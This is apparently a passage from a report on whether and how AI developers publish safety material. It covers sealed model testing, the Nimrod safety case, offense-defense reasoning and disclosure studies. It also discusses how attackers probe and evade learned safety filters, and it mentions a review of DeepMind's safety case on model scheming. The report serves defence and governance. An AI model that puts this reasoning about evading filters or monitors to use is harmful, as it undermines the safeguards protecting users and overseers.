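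The full agreement is not public either. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an AI safety forum, notes that outsiders therefore cannot find out whether or how the Forum enforces it. The comment also reasonably argues that a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers share worrying results privately with other labs when they would have blocked publication. Without a private channel, those results might not be shared at all. Private sharing is still a poor substitute for publication if it excludes the developers who most need help. The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Small firms that build products on other people's models would have to wait for whatever the Forum later decides to distribute.

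### Checking claims without seeing everything

The strongest objection to all these arrangements is that outsiders cannot check what a company withholds. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, finds this problem even where the testing software is open. Tang observes that a reader of a company's safety results cannot confirm that the published test record is complete or that the tested model is the one now on sale, since a company could change a model and keep its name. Tang proposes three steps that would let outsiders check some claims while the model itself stays secret.

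The first is for the company to publish a hash of every version it releases. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The company would also run the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which would let somebody with a copy repeat a test exactly.

The second step is to run the safety tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The hardware issues a signed statement of what ran inside, called an attestation. The sealed record would include complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs, so the company could not quietly drop the conversations that went badly.

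The third step is to deposit the tested model with a custodian, to be released on a schedule the company sets in advance. Tang gives the example of releasing it once publicly available models exceed it on every risk the company tracks. Anyone could then compare the hashes and rerun the tests. Until the release, the company could supply zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically that the model with a given hash produced a given answer, without revealing the model.

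Each step covers a gap in the others. A hash proves little until somebody can compare it with the model, so Tang needs the deposit. The deposit may stay closed for years, so the sealed test and the proofs matter. The release condition is the least convincing part because it requires people to agree on which risks to track and how to compare models on them, and a company that regrets its promise will have a strong incentive to dispute both.

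In August 2026, two organisations ran sealed tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without seeing the model's weights or showing Google their questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. AVERI, an institute for AI verification, used unreleased questions from MLCommons. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI's test worked. The parties approved the code, the hardware confirmed that the approved code was running, and the encrypted questions and weights went into the sealed environment. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, OpenMined's open-source software coordinated the submissions and approvals.

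With this method, evaluators no longer have to choose between handing over their questions and persuading a company to hand over its weights. Some trust is still needed, because the sealed environment ran on Google's own cloud service. Bicakci proposes the same kind of hardware for the grant-scoring problem, so that an outside verifier could confirm which model, rubric and instructions an agency used without revealing them to applicants. In principle, a company could also use the method for safeguards, proving that the filter on its live service was the one outside specialists had tested while keeping the filter's rules private.

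The technique could also help countries that do not trust each other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong calls for scientists in China, the US and elsewhere to develop independent checks that expose neither weights nor trade secrets. Rival governments might accept such checks even if they would never exchange models.

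However, these methods can verify only that a particular model gave particular answers to particular questions. They don't show whether the questions resemble real attacks or whether the safety argument built on the answers is sound, and people can properly dispute those points only if they can read the argument. Many safeguards are also outside the model, such as the staff who review suspicious accounts, so a hash of the model does not cover them. The GovAI report notes that current evaluations reveal little about controls on who gets access or about monitoring after release. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because some risks do not show up in the answers. That requires more access than the Gemini test gave, and stronger security.

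A verified result may also have no effect on what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said in an interview that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). If a sealed record showed that a model had failed its safety test, the company could still release the model unless a law, a contract or its customers prevented it.

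## The case that templates produce documents rather than safety

Some sceptics doubt that safety methods are worth having, which people on both sides of the argument over disclosure usually take for granted. They think a template can make an organisation worse at finding dangers, because its staff start to treat the finished document as the goal. If they are right, publishing a template can spread the problem to everyone who downloads it.

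### How a form can replace thinking

Sceptics argue that a template lets engineers start by filling in blanks, instead of asking how the system could hurt someone, as they would have to with a blank page. The quickest way to fill in the blanks is to use existing documents. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, calls the result an "apologetic" safety case, meaning the best argument people can make from the evidence they happen to have. The manual also advises organisations to worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, since engineers may be forcing new problems into an old structure.

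The finished document then looks like assurance. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained of military safety cases whose length gave them a "thud factor" and helped consultants justify their invoices. Secretaries at the consultancies had prepared some. Diagrams can be just as misleading, and he had seen some that were yards long.

Finally, reviewers check the document instead of the system. A reviewer can spot an empty field in a minute, but may need a factory visit or a month of testing to find out whether an answer is true. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits of safety cases tended to follow paper trails, and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

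These complaints are about safety cases in general, and none of the steps is inevitable. But templates are meant to save effort, and sceptics worry that people who use them will skip the work that would have found the hazard. Surgeons have had a similar argument about checklists.

### The Nimrod safety case

The sceptics' best-known example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

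Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into a compartment, where a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees ignited it. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. Because the valve and the duct both worked as designed, finding the danger required thinking about how the parts would interact rather than testing each one separately.

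The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to make somebody do that. The review's executive summary, reproduced online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations produced it between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser. The work cost several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in it, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Anyone who wanted to see all of it had to use a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

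BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the job. The fire hazard from the hot duct was both open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Some entries were complete but false, as the manual records:

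| Entry in the safety case | The real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts at all |
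| A fuel coupling will leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Anyone who flew the Nimrod could have corrected the entry about the duct. Haddon-Cave blamed all three organisations and criticised individual managers at each. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had distracted the ministry from airworthiness. Nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

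The review made 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter. He wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write them, rather than contractors, and wanted crews and maintainers to have a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The government rejected the new name but accepted 80 of the recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), which was created in response to the review.

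Nimrod is strong evidence that a safety case can be worthless and still satisfy the people who sign it, but weaker evidence that safety cases do harm. The false entry about fire suppression may well have discouraged people from looking further, but the aircraft's flaws were decades older than the document, and XV230 would probably have caught fire without it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss, and in 2017 he still called the method "invaluable". He did not blame a shared template, but one of his six principles was that a safety case should be "home-grown", which is in tension with copying its structure from another organization.

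The reforms did not end the problem. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, which draws on a 2016 study, reports that safety cases had too often become collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to a claim about safety.

### What AI developers borrowed

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, worry that AI developers could repeat this mistake. They think frontier AI researchers took the name, diagrams and reputation of safety cases from engineering but left out much of the work that goes into them.

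In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. They list the hazards, remove the ones they can and reduce the rest. Someone with the authority then formally accepts the remaining risk. Most AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing too dangerous and argues that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and that nobody would accept "it did not crash when we tested it" as the whole argument.

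The success of safety cases in other dangerous industries is a common reason for using them in AI, but it is no reason to trust an AI safety case if developers leave out the methods those industries use.

The criticism applies to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which starts from a model that already exists. But an AI developer can't fully copy aircraft engineers. Feakins and colleagues accept that some dangers cannot be removed by design, and show what a developer could still do about a model's knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some of that knowledge comes from the training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further protections because that training is imperfect, and records the risks it accepts. One such risk might be that training on people's ratings makes the model more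 likely to flatter its users.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more basically that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development onwards. That fairly describes the ideal, but defenders of safety cases have given the same reply for years. In *Measurement + Control*, a 2013 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a supporter of explicit safety arguments conceded that the defence "that's not proper use of safety cases" was becoming weaker.

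Feakins and colleagues offer their own sample argument, with separate controls for development, deployment and the period afterwards. They support it with published research rather than evidence about one real model, so it is a better blueprint but does not show that following it makes anyone safer. Buhl and colleagues concede that evidence of such a benefit is scarce. One of Feakins's co-authors had already conceded this in *Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Alexander, 2021), which observed that supporters had relied on theory and plausible common-sense arguments. Hawkins was also the lead author of AMLAS, so this doubt comes from people who write templates themselves.

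### How one weak template spreads

A gap in a popular template can endanger every system whose developers rely on it, rather than the single system covered by a home-made safety case. Early templates have an advantage that has little to do with quality, because later authors build on them, reviewers learn to read them, and a company that has filled one in is reluctant to start again.

AI safety cases already draw on few sources. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute built its templates directly on a 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, and that the International AI Safety Report relied on the same framework and on Buhl and colleagues to define a safety case. They also find that one claim in the cyber template, that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. A developer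 who copied that part could insert its test results without noticing that a step was missing. The step would be easy to add to the template, but adding it would not correct the copies other people had already completed.

Their other example is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But Clymer and colleagues used the term for a document that argues the system is dangerous. Commissioning one is probably a good idea even though the ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's new name for safety cases.

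Publishing a template does not ensure that anyone can use it well. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) distinguish between what an organisation releases, what other people can do with it, and whether the hoped-for benefits follow. They imagine a language model for a minority dialect, released with its code, its data and a permissive licence. The dialect's speakers may still be unable to adapt it, because they lack the money to maintain it or do not know that "open source" means they may change it. The example concerns AI models, but templates can fail in the same way. A small firm with nobody who knows how to look for hazards can download a free template and fill it in without changing its product.

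Paris and Rismani also stress feedback, such as a channel for reporting errors. Feedback matters even more for a template, because a user who finds a blind spot can warn other users only if someone maintains the original and knows who has copied it.

### The template authors' reply

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of common templates also causes problems. One team's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's, so nobody can compare them. A pattern also lets a team use reasoning it might not have thought of. For example, many AI systems do work for which there is no agreed right answer, and one of the paper's patterns deals with this by comparing the system with whatever it will replace. Without that pattern, a small team with no safety specialist could easily spend months looking for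 a definitive set of right answers.

Their other argument is that a template makes gaps visible. In ordinary prose, a skilled writer can move from a test result to a reassuring conclusion without the argument that should connect them. If the claim, the argument and the evidence each have their own place, a missing argument leaves an empty space. Filling in a template exposed a failure in SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

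The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case supports this point. DeepMind had written down a premise that many companies would have left unstated, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* could therefore test it against past events. One counterexample was the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers also noticed that the case never defined "severe harm". A good template might have caught the missing definition, but no template would have supplied the CrowdStrike example. Finding it took people who were trying to prove the argument wrong, and the whole review took six of them about four months of combined work.

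Lee and colleagues also propose software that would update a safety case automatically after each round of testing, and a second tool to help reviewers check that the case is complete and consistent and that its evidence is authentic. Automatic updates would keep safety cases up to date, but they would also make the sceptics' first worry worse, because the document could change without anyone having thought about the system.

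### One blank, filled in twice

Suppose the Nimrod engineers had used a template with this blank for each compartment: {how the crew would detect and put out a fire here}. A bad answer, based on what the real safety case contained, is:

> Fire detection and suppression system.

A good answer might be:

> This compartment has no detector or extinguisher, and nobody can reach it in flight. It contains a duct that runs at about 400 degrees for most of the flight. Engineers from RAF Kinloss checked this on the aircraft. The hazard is still open, and the duct should stay off in flight until we have fixed it.

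The sceptics are right that a hurried reviewer who counted completed blanks would pass the bad answer, because it looks finished, and send back the good one. The good answer shows that a hazard is still open, which creates work for everybody.

In the template's defense, the blank made the engineers give a specific answer about fire suppression, which they might never have mentioned in free prose. Their answer is wrong, but it is specific enough that one look inside the compartment would disprove it. A second blank, for the name of the person who looked and the date, would make a wrong answer harder to write by accident. It would still do little good if, as with the real Nimrod, nobody showed the document to the people who maintained the aircraft.

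Even the good answer leaves out the valve that the fuel probably came from, because the valve was outside the compartment. An engineer who worked through the template one compartment at a time could answer every question truthfully and still miss the most likely cause of the fire. If other manufacturers had adopted the same template, it would not have prompted their engineers to look for that cause either.

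## Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

People who disagree about whether publishing safety methods helps attackers more than defenders tend to argue from examples, and both sides have good ones. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) takes a more systematic approach, breaking the effect of a publication into factors that could be estimated case by case.

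### What the balance depends on

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from other attackers. If they would, publishing it does little harm. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that there is no point in holding back a result because a rival group will soon publish it. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

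Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise. Knowledge meant for defence can also help an attacker, since a detector's design contains clues about how to avoid it.

Publication helps some attackers much more than others. A government hacking unit may gain nothing because it already has the knowledge, and a novice may gain nothing because the paper is too hard. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this range depends on what the researchers release, since a new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, while finished code mainly helps people who could not have written it.

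Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many more people will work on a defence because of the publication, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

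The framework covers only security. It leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as faster science and more public oversight of AI companies, so a publication that slightly helps attackers might still be worthwhile.

### The trouble with borrowing from computer security

The researcher who published the master-key flaw came from computer security, where people normally disclose the flaws they find, at least after warning the company that can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against adopting this practice without checking that the reasons for it also apply to AI.

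In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also cited computer security, but to argue against holding the models back. Two master's students who had rebuilt a version of GPT-2 published it to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

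Openness works well for software because a vendor can often patch a flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw by themselves. These conditions don't hold for many misuses of AI. For example, criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

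That conclusion is about research that can be misused directly, such as a text generator, and it is too pessimistic for most safety methods. A pre-release checklist, for example, is hard to misuse. Filters are a more difficult case. A company that runs a filter on its own servers can update it for every customer at once, much as a website owner can. But if 30 small firms have copied the published settings, each has to notice the problem and update its own filter.

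### A calculation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the factors combine. Suppose 50 developers could use a new safety case template and 20% of them adopt it. The template cuts the expected harm from each adopter's system by 5%, from 10 units to 9.5. Attackers learn a little from the template about what developers check, which raises their chance of causing a 1,000-unit disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

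Now suppose a company publishes the exact settings of its filter. Only one other developer has a product similar enough to use them, and it also saves half a unit. Attackers learn much more this time, and their chance of causing the disaster rises by one percentage point.

| What is published (invented numbers) | Gain from safer systems | Cost from better attacks | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 50 × 20% × 10 × 5% = 5 | 1,000 × 0.1% = 1 | +4 |
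| Filter settings | 1 × 10 × 5% = 0.5 | 1,000 × 1% = 10 | −9.5 |
| Filter settings that attackers had a 95% chance of learning anyway | 0.5 | 10 × 5% = 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, publication makes a difference only in the 5% of cases where attackers would otherwise have stayed ignorant. The harm therefore falls from 10 units to 0.5, which equals the benefit.

Publishing the template would still do more good than harm if the estimates were somewhat wrong. Two adopters would be enough to offset the harm, and if half of the ten would have written something equally good without it, the gain would still be 2.5 units. The filter settings would need 20 adopters to offset their harm. Their result also depends heavily on the assumed 95% chance that attackers would work out the settings anyway. At 90%, the harm is 1 unit, twice the gain, and two sensible people could easily disagree by that much.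 A single figure also hides differences between attackers, since a government agency might be almost certain to work out the settings and a lone amateur very unlikely to. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all the potential wrongdoers together, rather than only the most capable.

A more basic difficulty is that, because the disaster is so large, the answer depends on tiny differences in probability. If the template raised the attackers' chance by 0.5 points instead of 0.1, its advantage would disappear, and nobody can measure a difference of 0.4 points in the chance of something that has never happened. The calculation still helps two people find which number they disagree about.

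### Kerckhoffs's principle and learned filters

People who favour openness often say that "security through obscurity" doesn't work. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a secret, nowadays usually a long random number, and if it leaks, its owner can replace it in seconds and keep the rest of the system.

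The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, follows this principle. Its design has been public since before the US government adopted it in 2001, and researchers have been trying to break it ever since, testing their attacks on weakened versions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. That attack is still far too slow to use, and it does not affect the full cipher. AES users have good reason to trust the cipher because it has withstood 25 years of public attacks.

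A learned filter (a model trained on examples to recognise harmful requests) fits the principle poorly because it has no separate key. What it has learned is spread across millions or billions of numbers. If those numbers leak, the company has to train another filter, which is likely to make similar mistakes if it is trained on similar examples.

The filter's written rules also differ from a key. Anyone can guess roughly what a filter against biological weapons blocks, and every request it blocks or allows reveals a little more about its rules. A good key is a random number that is practically impossible to guess, and using it reveals nothing about it. Secrecy therefore protects a filter less than it protects a key. Publishing details of a filter can still do more harm than publishing a cipher's design, because a well-designed cipher is just as secure when its design is known. According to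 Shevlane and Dafoe, attackers can often adapt their systems to evade a detector, which is one reason not to make detectors freely available.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason for a company to design its defences on the assumption that attackers will learn the rules. It doesn't follow that the company should publish them. A filter that fails as soon as someone reads its rules is a bad filter, but a decent one may still last longer if attackers have to work the rules out.

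Some parts of AI safety resemble a cryptographic key. An evaluator can publish its method for writing test questions, keep the questions themselves secret, and write new ones if they leak.

### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

Computer security has the best data on disclosure because researchers have recorded software flaws for decades. The records support some of the case for openness. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public. The likely reason is that customers start complaining.

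Disclosure speeds up attackers as well. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws announced publicly at once with flaws first reported privately, using 2.4 billion intrusion-detection alerts from 960 firms. After an immediate announcement, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. On the LSE's business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra inferred that firms had put countermeasures in place faster, leading attackers to give up and move on to other flaws.

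The same total number of attacks can do more harm if they come early, because firms that respond slowly suffer more. The authors suggest that weaker and poorer groups may bear more of this harm. Immediate disclosure also had a greater effect when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers choose times when security staff are overloaded. AI models are now finding flaws in large numbers, so security staff may be overloaded most of the time.

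Even a patch gives attackers information, since they can study what it changed. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006) found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks on it, while patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks that gradually declined. A patch can also draw attention to similar flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Microsoft announced a fix for a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing product, and Chinese state hackers began exploiting a similar, unpatched flaw days later. This matters for AI filters because correcting one error may leave many others like it.

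*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a study of 18 flaws that attackers had been exploiting in secret for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. This is compatible with Mitra and Ransbotham's finding of no change in the total volume of attacks, because they compared two ways of making a flaw public and did not compare disclosure with silence. But the study of 18 flaws also shows that silence did not protect the original victims, who went most of a year without knowing they had anything to fix.

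Attackers often know about a flaw before the public does. The security firm VulnCheck reported that hackers attacked nearly 30% of the flaws in its 2025 list of exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day of disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. The list covers only flaws known to have been attacked, which are a small minority of all flaws. For the rest of the list, attackers either learned of the flaws later or waited to use them.

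Disclosure appears most harmful when someone releases working attack code before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports Cyentia Institute research that found a strong relationship between releasing such code and real attacks. Wade Baker, the institute's co-founder, thought early release seemed to make companies less secure. However, the published code may only have helped antivirus firms notice attacks that were happening anyway.

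The most recent evidence is better for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which were not eligible. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4% of the firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and this share fell by about two thirds.

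The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell only because the number of disclosed flaws rose, while the number exploited did not change. More importantly, hundreds of additional disclosures did not lead to additional attacks. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the patches, and the study compares firms in countries with different disclosure rules.

All these studies rely on poor records. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, they found a dated record of a patch for only 15.7%. Most of the exploitation dates were simply the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be years after the attacks began. This affects a popular statistic from the security company Rapid7. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median time between a flaw's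 publication and its appearance in the US government's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. Attackers may have become faster, but the catalogue's maintainers may also have started listing flaws sooner.

Taken together, the studies support disclosing a flaw once a patch is ready, but they provide much less support for disclosing one that nobody can fix yet. A filter's weaknesses often have no fix yet.

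### HAWK: a weakness found before anyone depended on the system

The HAWK digital signature scheme shows how well openness can work when a design is published before anyone uses it. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers wanted signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge, and they submitted the scheme to a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST publishes every entry so that people can look for flaws. In May 2026 it chose HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round.

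The researchers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that HAWK would be much easier to break if someone found a certain hidden symmetry in its mathematics, but they did not know how to find one. Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, which its designers had provided as a practice target, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack should take under four hours on a large server. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack, but were much weaker than their designers had claimed.

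Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the size of its keys would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete. Nobody had to install a patch, because HAWK was not in use.

The withdrawal looks a little faster than it was, because Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, giving them weeks to check it and consider their options. The design was already public, Anthropic warned the designers privately, and the attack was then published in full, which is the usual sequence for software flaws.

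It is unclear whether keeping the attack secret would have achieved much. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later that week, and van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing, which suggests that other people were close. But Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, observed that the last step is easier for someone who knows where they are going. If the human had heard that an attack existed, the timing is weaker evidence that somebody would soon have found it independently.

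Openness also helped researchers correct a mistaken attack. On 25 June four other researchers published a paper arguing that HAWK could be broken far more thoroughly if four unproven assumptions were true. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes spending two days building the attack with help from AI models. A step that succeeded 17 times in 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of the problem failed in all 51 attempts when the size doubled. Saarinen traced the failure to one of the assumptions and published the result on 5 July. One of the four researchers later accepted that the assumption was invalid.

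HAWK is strong evidence for publishing a defence before anyone relies on it. AI developers could do the same with a new type of filter by inviting outsiders to attack it for a few months before using it to guard a dangerous model. But cryptographers have an advantage, because they agree on what counts as breaking a signature scheme and can check an attack by running it, whereas nobody can quickly demonstrate that a safety case template is broken.

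### Which safety material to publish

Methods and blank templates are the easiest material to justify publishing, because many developers could use them and they contain little that helps an attacker. This judgement is based on Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, since none of the disclosure studies above measured what attackers do with a template. If it is wrong, that is most likely because very few developers benefit, not because attackers benefit a great deal.

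Publishing test software also helps defenders more than attackers, though by a smaller margin. A program that searches for misbehaviour in a model can help an attacker look for weaknesses, but skilled attackers can write their own, and defenders have many more models to test.

Experience with software suggests that developers should fix the weaknesses described in a completed safety case before publishing it. If a weakness has no fix, the passage describing it belongs in a restricted tier. A developer that publishes its case before release can also get the kind of review that HAWK had, while plans are still easier to change.

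Test content is the part most like a key, so it makes sense to publish a few samples and withhold the rest.

Whether to publish a safeguard's exact settings depends on what it protects against. If the worst outcome is a 1,000-unit disaster, secrecy is better in the invented calculation unless attackers are nearly certain to learn the settings anyway. If the worst outcome is 10 units of harm, the same one-point rise adds only 0.1 units of expected harm, and a single adopter justifies publication. OpenAI's rules for teenagers are probably in this lower-harm category, but a filter against biological weapons is not.

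The one-point rise is the assumed number that most needs to be replaced with a measured one. Companies that already pay specialists to attack their filters could estimate it by giving the settings to a random half of the specialists and comparing how often each half gets through.

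## Safety case templates: who has used them and what they changed

A blank safety case template reveals little to attackers, so the value of publishing one depends mainly on whether others use it and whether it helps them. AMLAS, the University of York's free method for machine-learning components, has the best public record of use. Engineers have tried it on a simulated car, a satellite system and hospital software, and one team published everything it produced. Templates for frontier AI models are newer, and who uses them is much less clear.

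### The six stages of AMLAS

A team develops the safety case by working through AMLAS while building the component. Each stage produces documents, data or test results, which the team cites in that stage's part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues illustrate all six stages with their stop-sign detector.

| Stage | What the team produces | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the component, with descriptions of the component, the whole system and its surroundings | Find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
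| 2. Requirements | The same requirements as measurable targets for a model, with evidence that the targets are right | An accuracy score of at least 0.90, even in rain, fog or glare, or when a sign is damaged or partly hidden |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, and separate sets of data for development, internal testing and verification | Remove German signs, because the car will drive in the UK; add artificial images of heavy rain, because there are too few real ones |
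| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Train many models, then choose one with a good balance between missed signs and false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Test results on data that the developers have not used | Find out how thick the fog must be before the score falls below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the equipment, and test results from the finished system | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which stores the model's numbers less precisely |

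Stage 2 is harder than it looks because the car needs a sign's position in metres, but the model is scored on how well the box it draws overlaps the sign in the image. The engineers have to calculate real distances from the images and show that a model with a good enough score will also place signs accurately enough. Otherwise, the model can pass every test and the car can still stop in the wrong place.

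In stage 3 the team has to argue that its data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Balance is hard to achieve because the situations that matter most for safety are often the hardest to photograph. In stage 5 the testers work independently of the developers and include difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. If the model fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

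AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with a method for the safety of the whole system.

### SMIRK: a safety case that anyone can read

Borg and colleagues followed all six stages for SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system, and published the results. When the simulated car's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends a camera image to a model that looks for pedestrians. A second model, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the image resembles the training data. If the image is too different, SMIRK does not brake, because unnecessary emergency braking can also kill people.

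The team kept the conditions easy, with a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 items, from requirements to test results.

One requirement was that SMIRK make false detections in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres. The developers tuned the pedestrian model to meet this limit on their own data, but it failed on new people and shapes.

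| | Limit | Internal test, model alone | Internal test, with anomaly detector | Verification, model alone | Verification, with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
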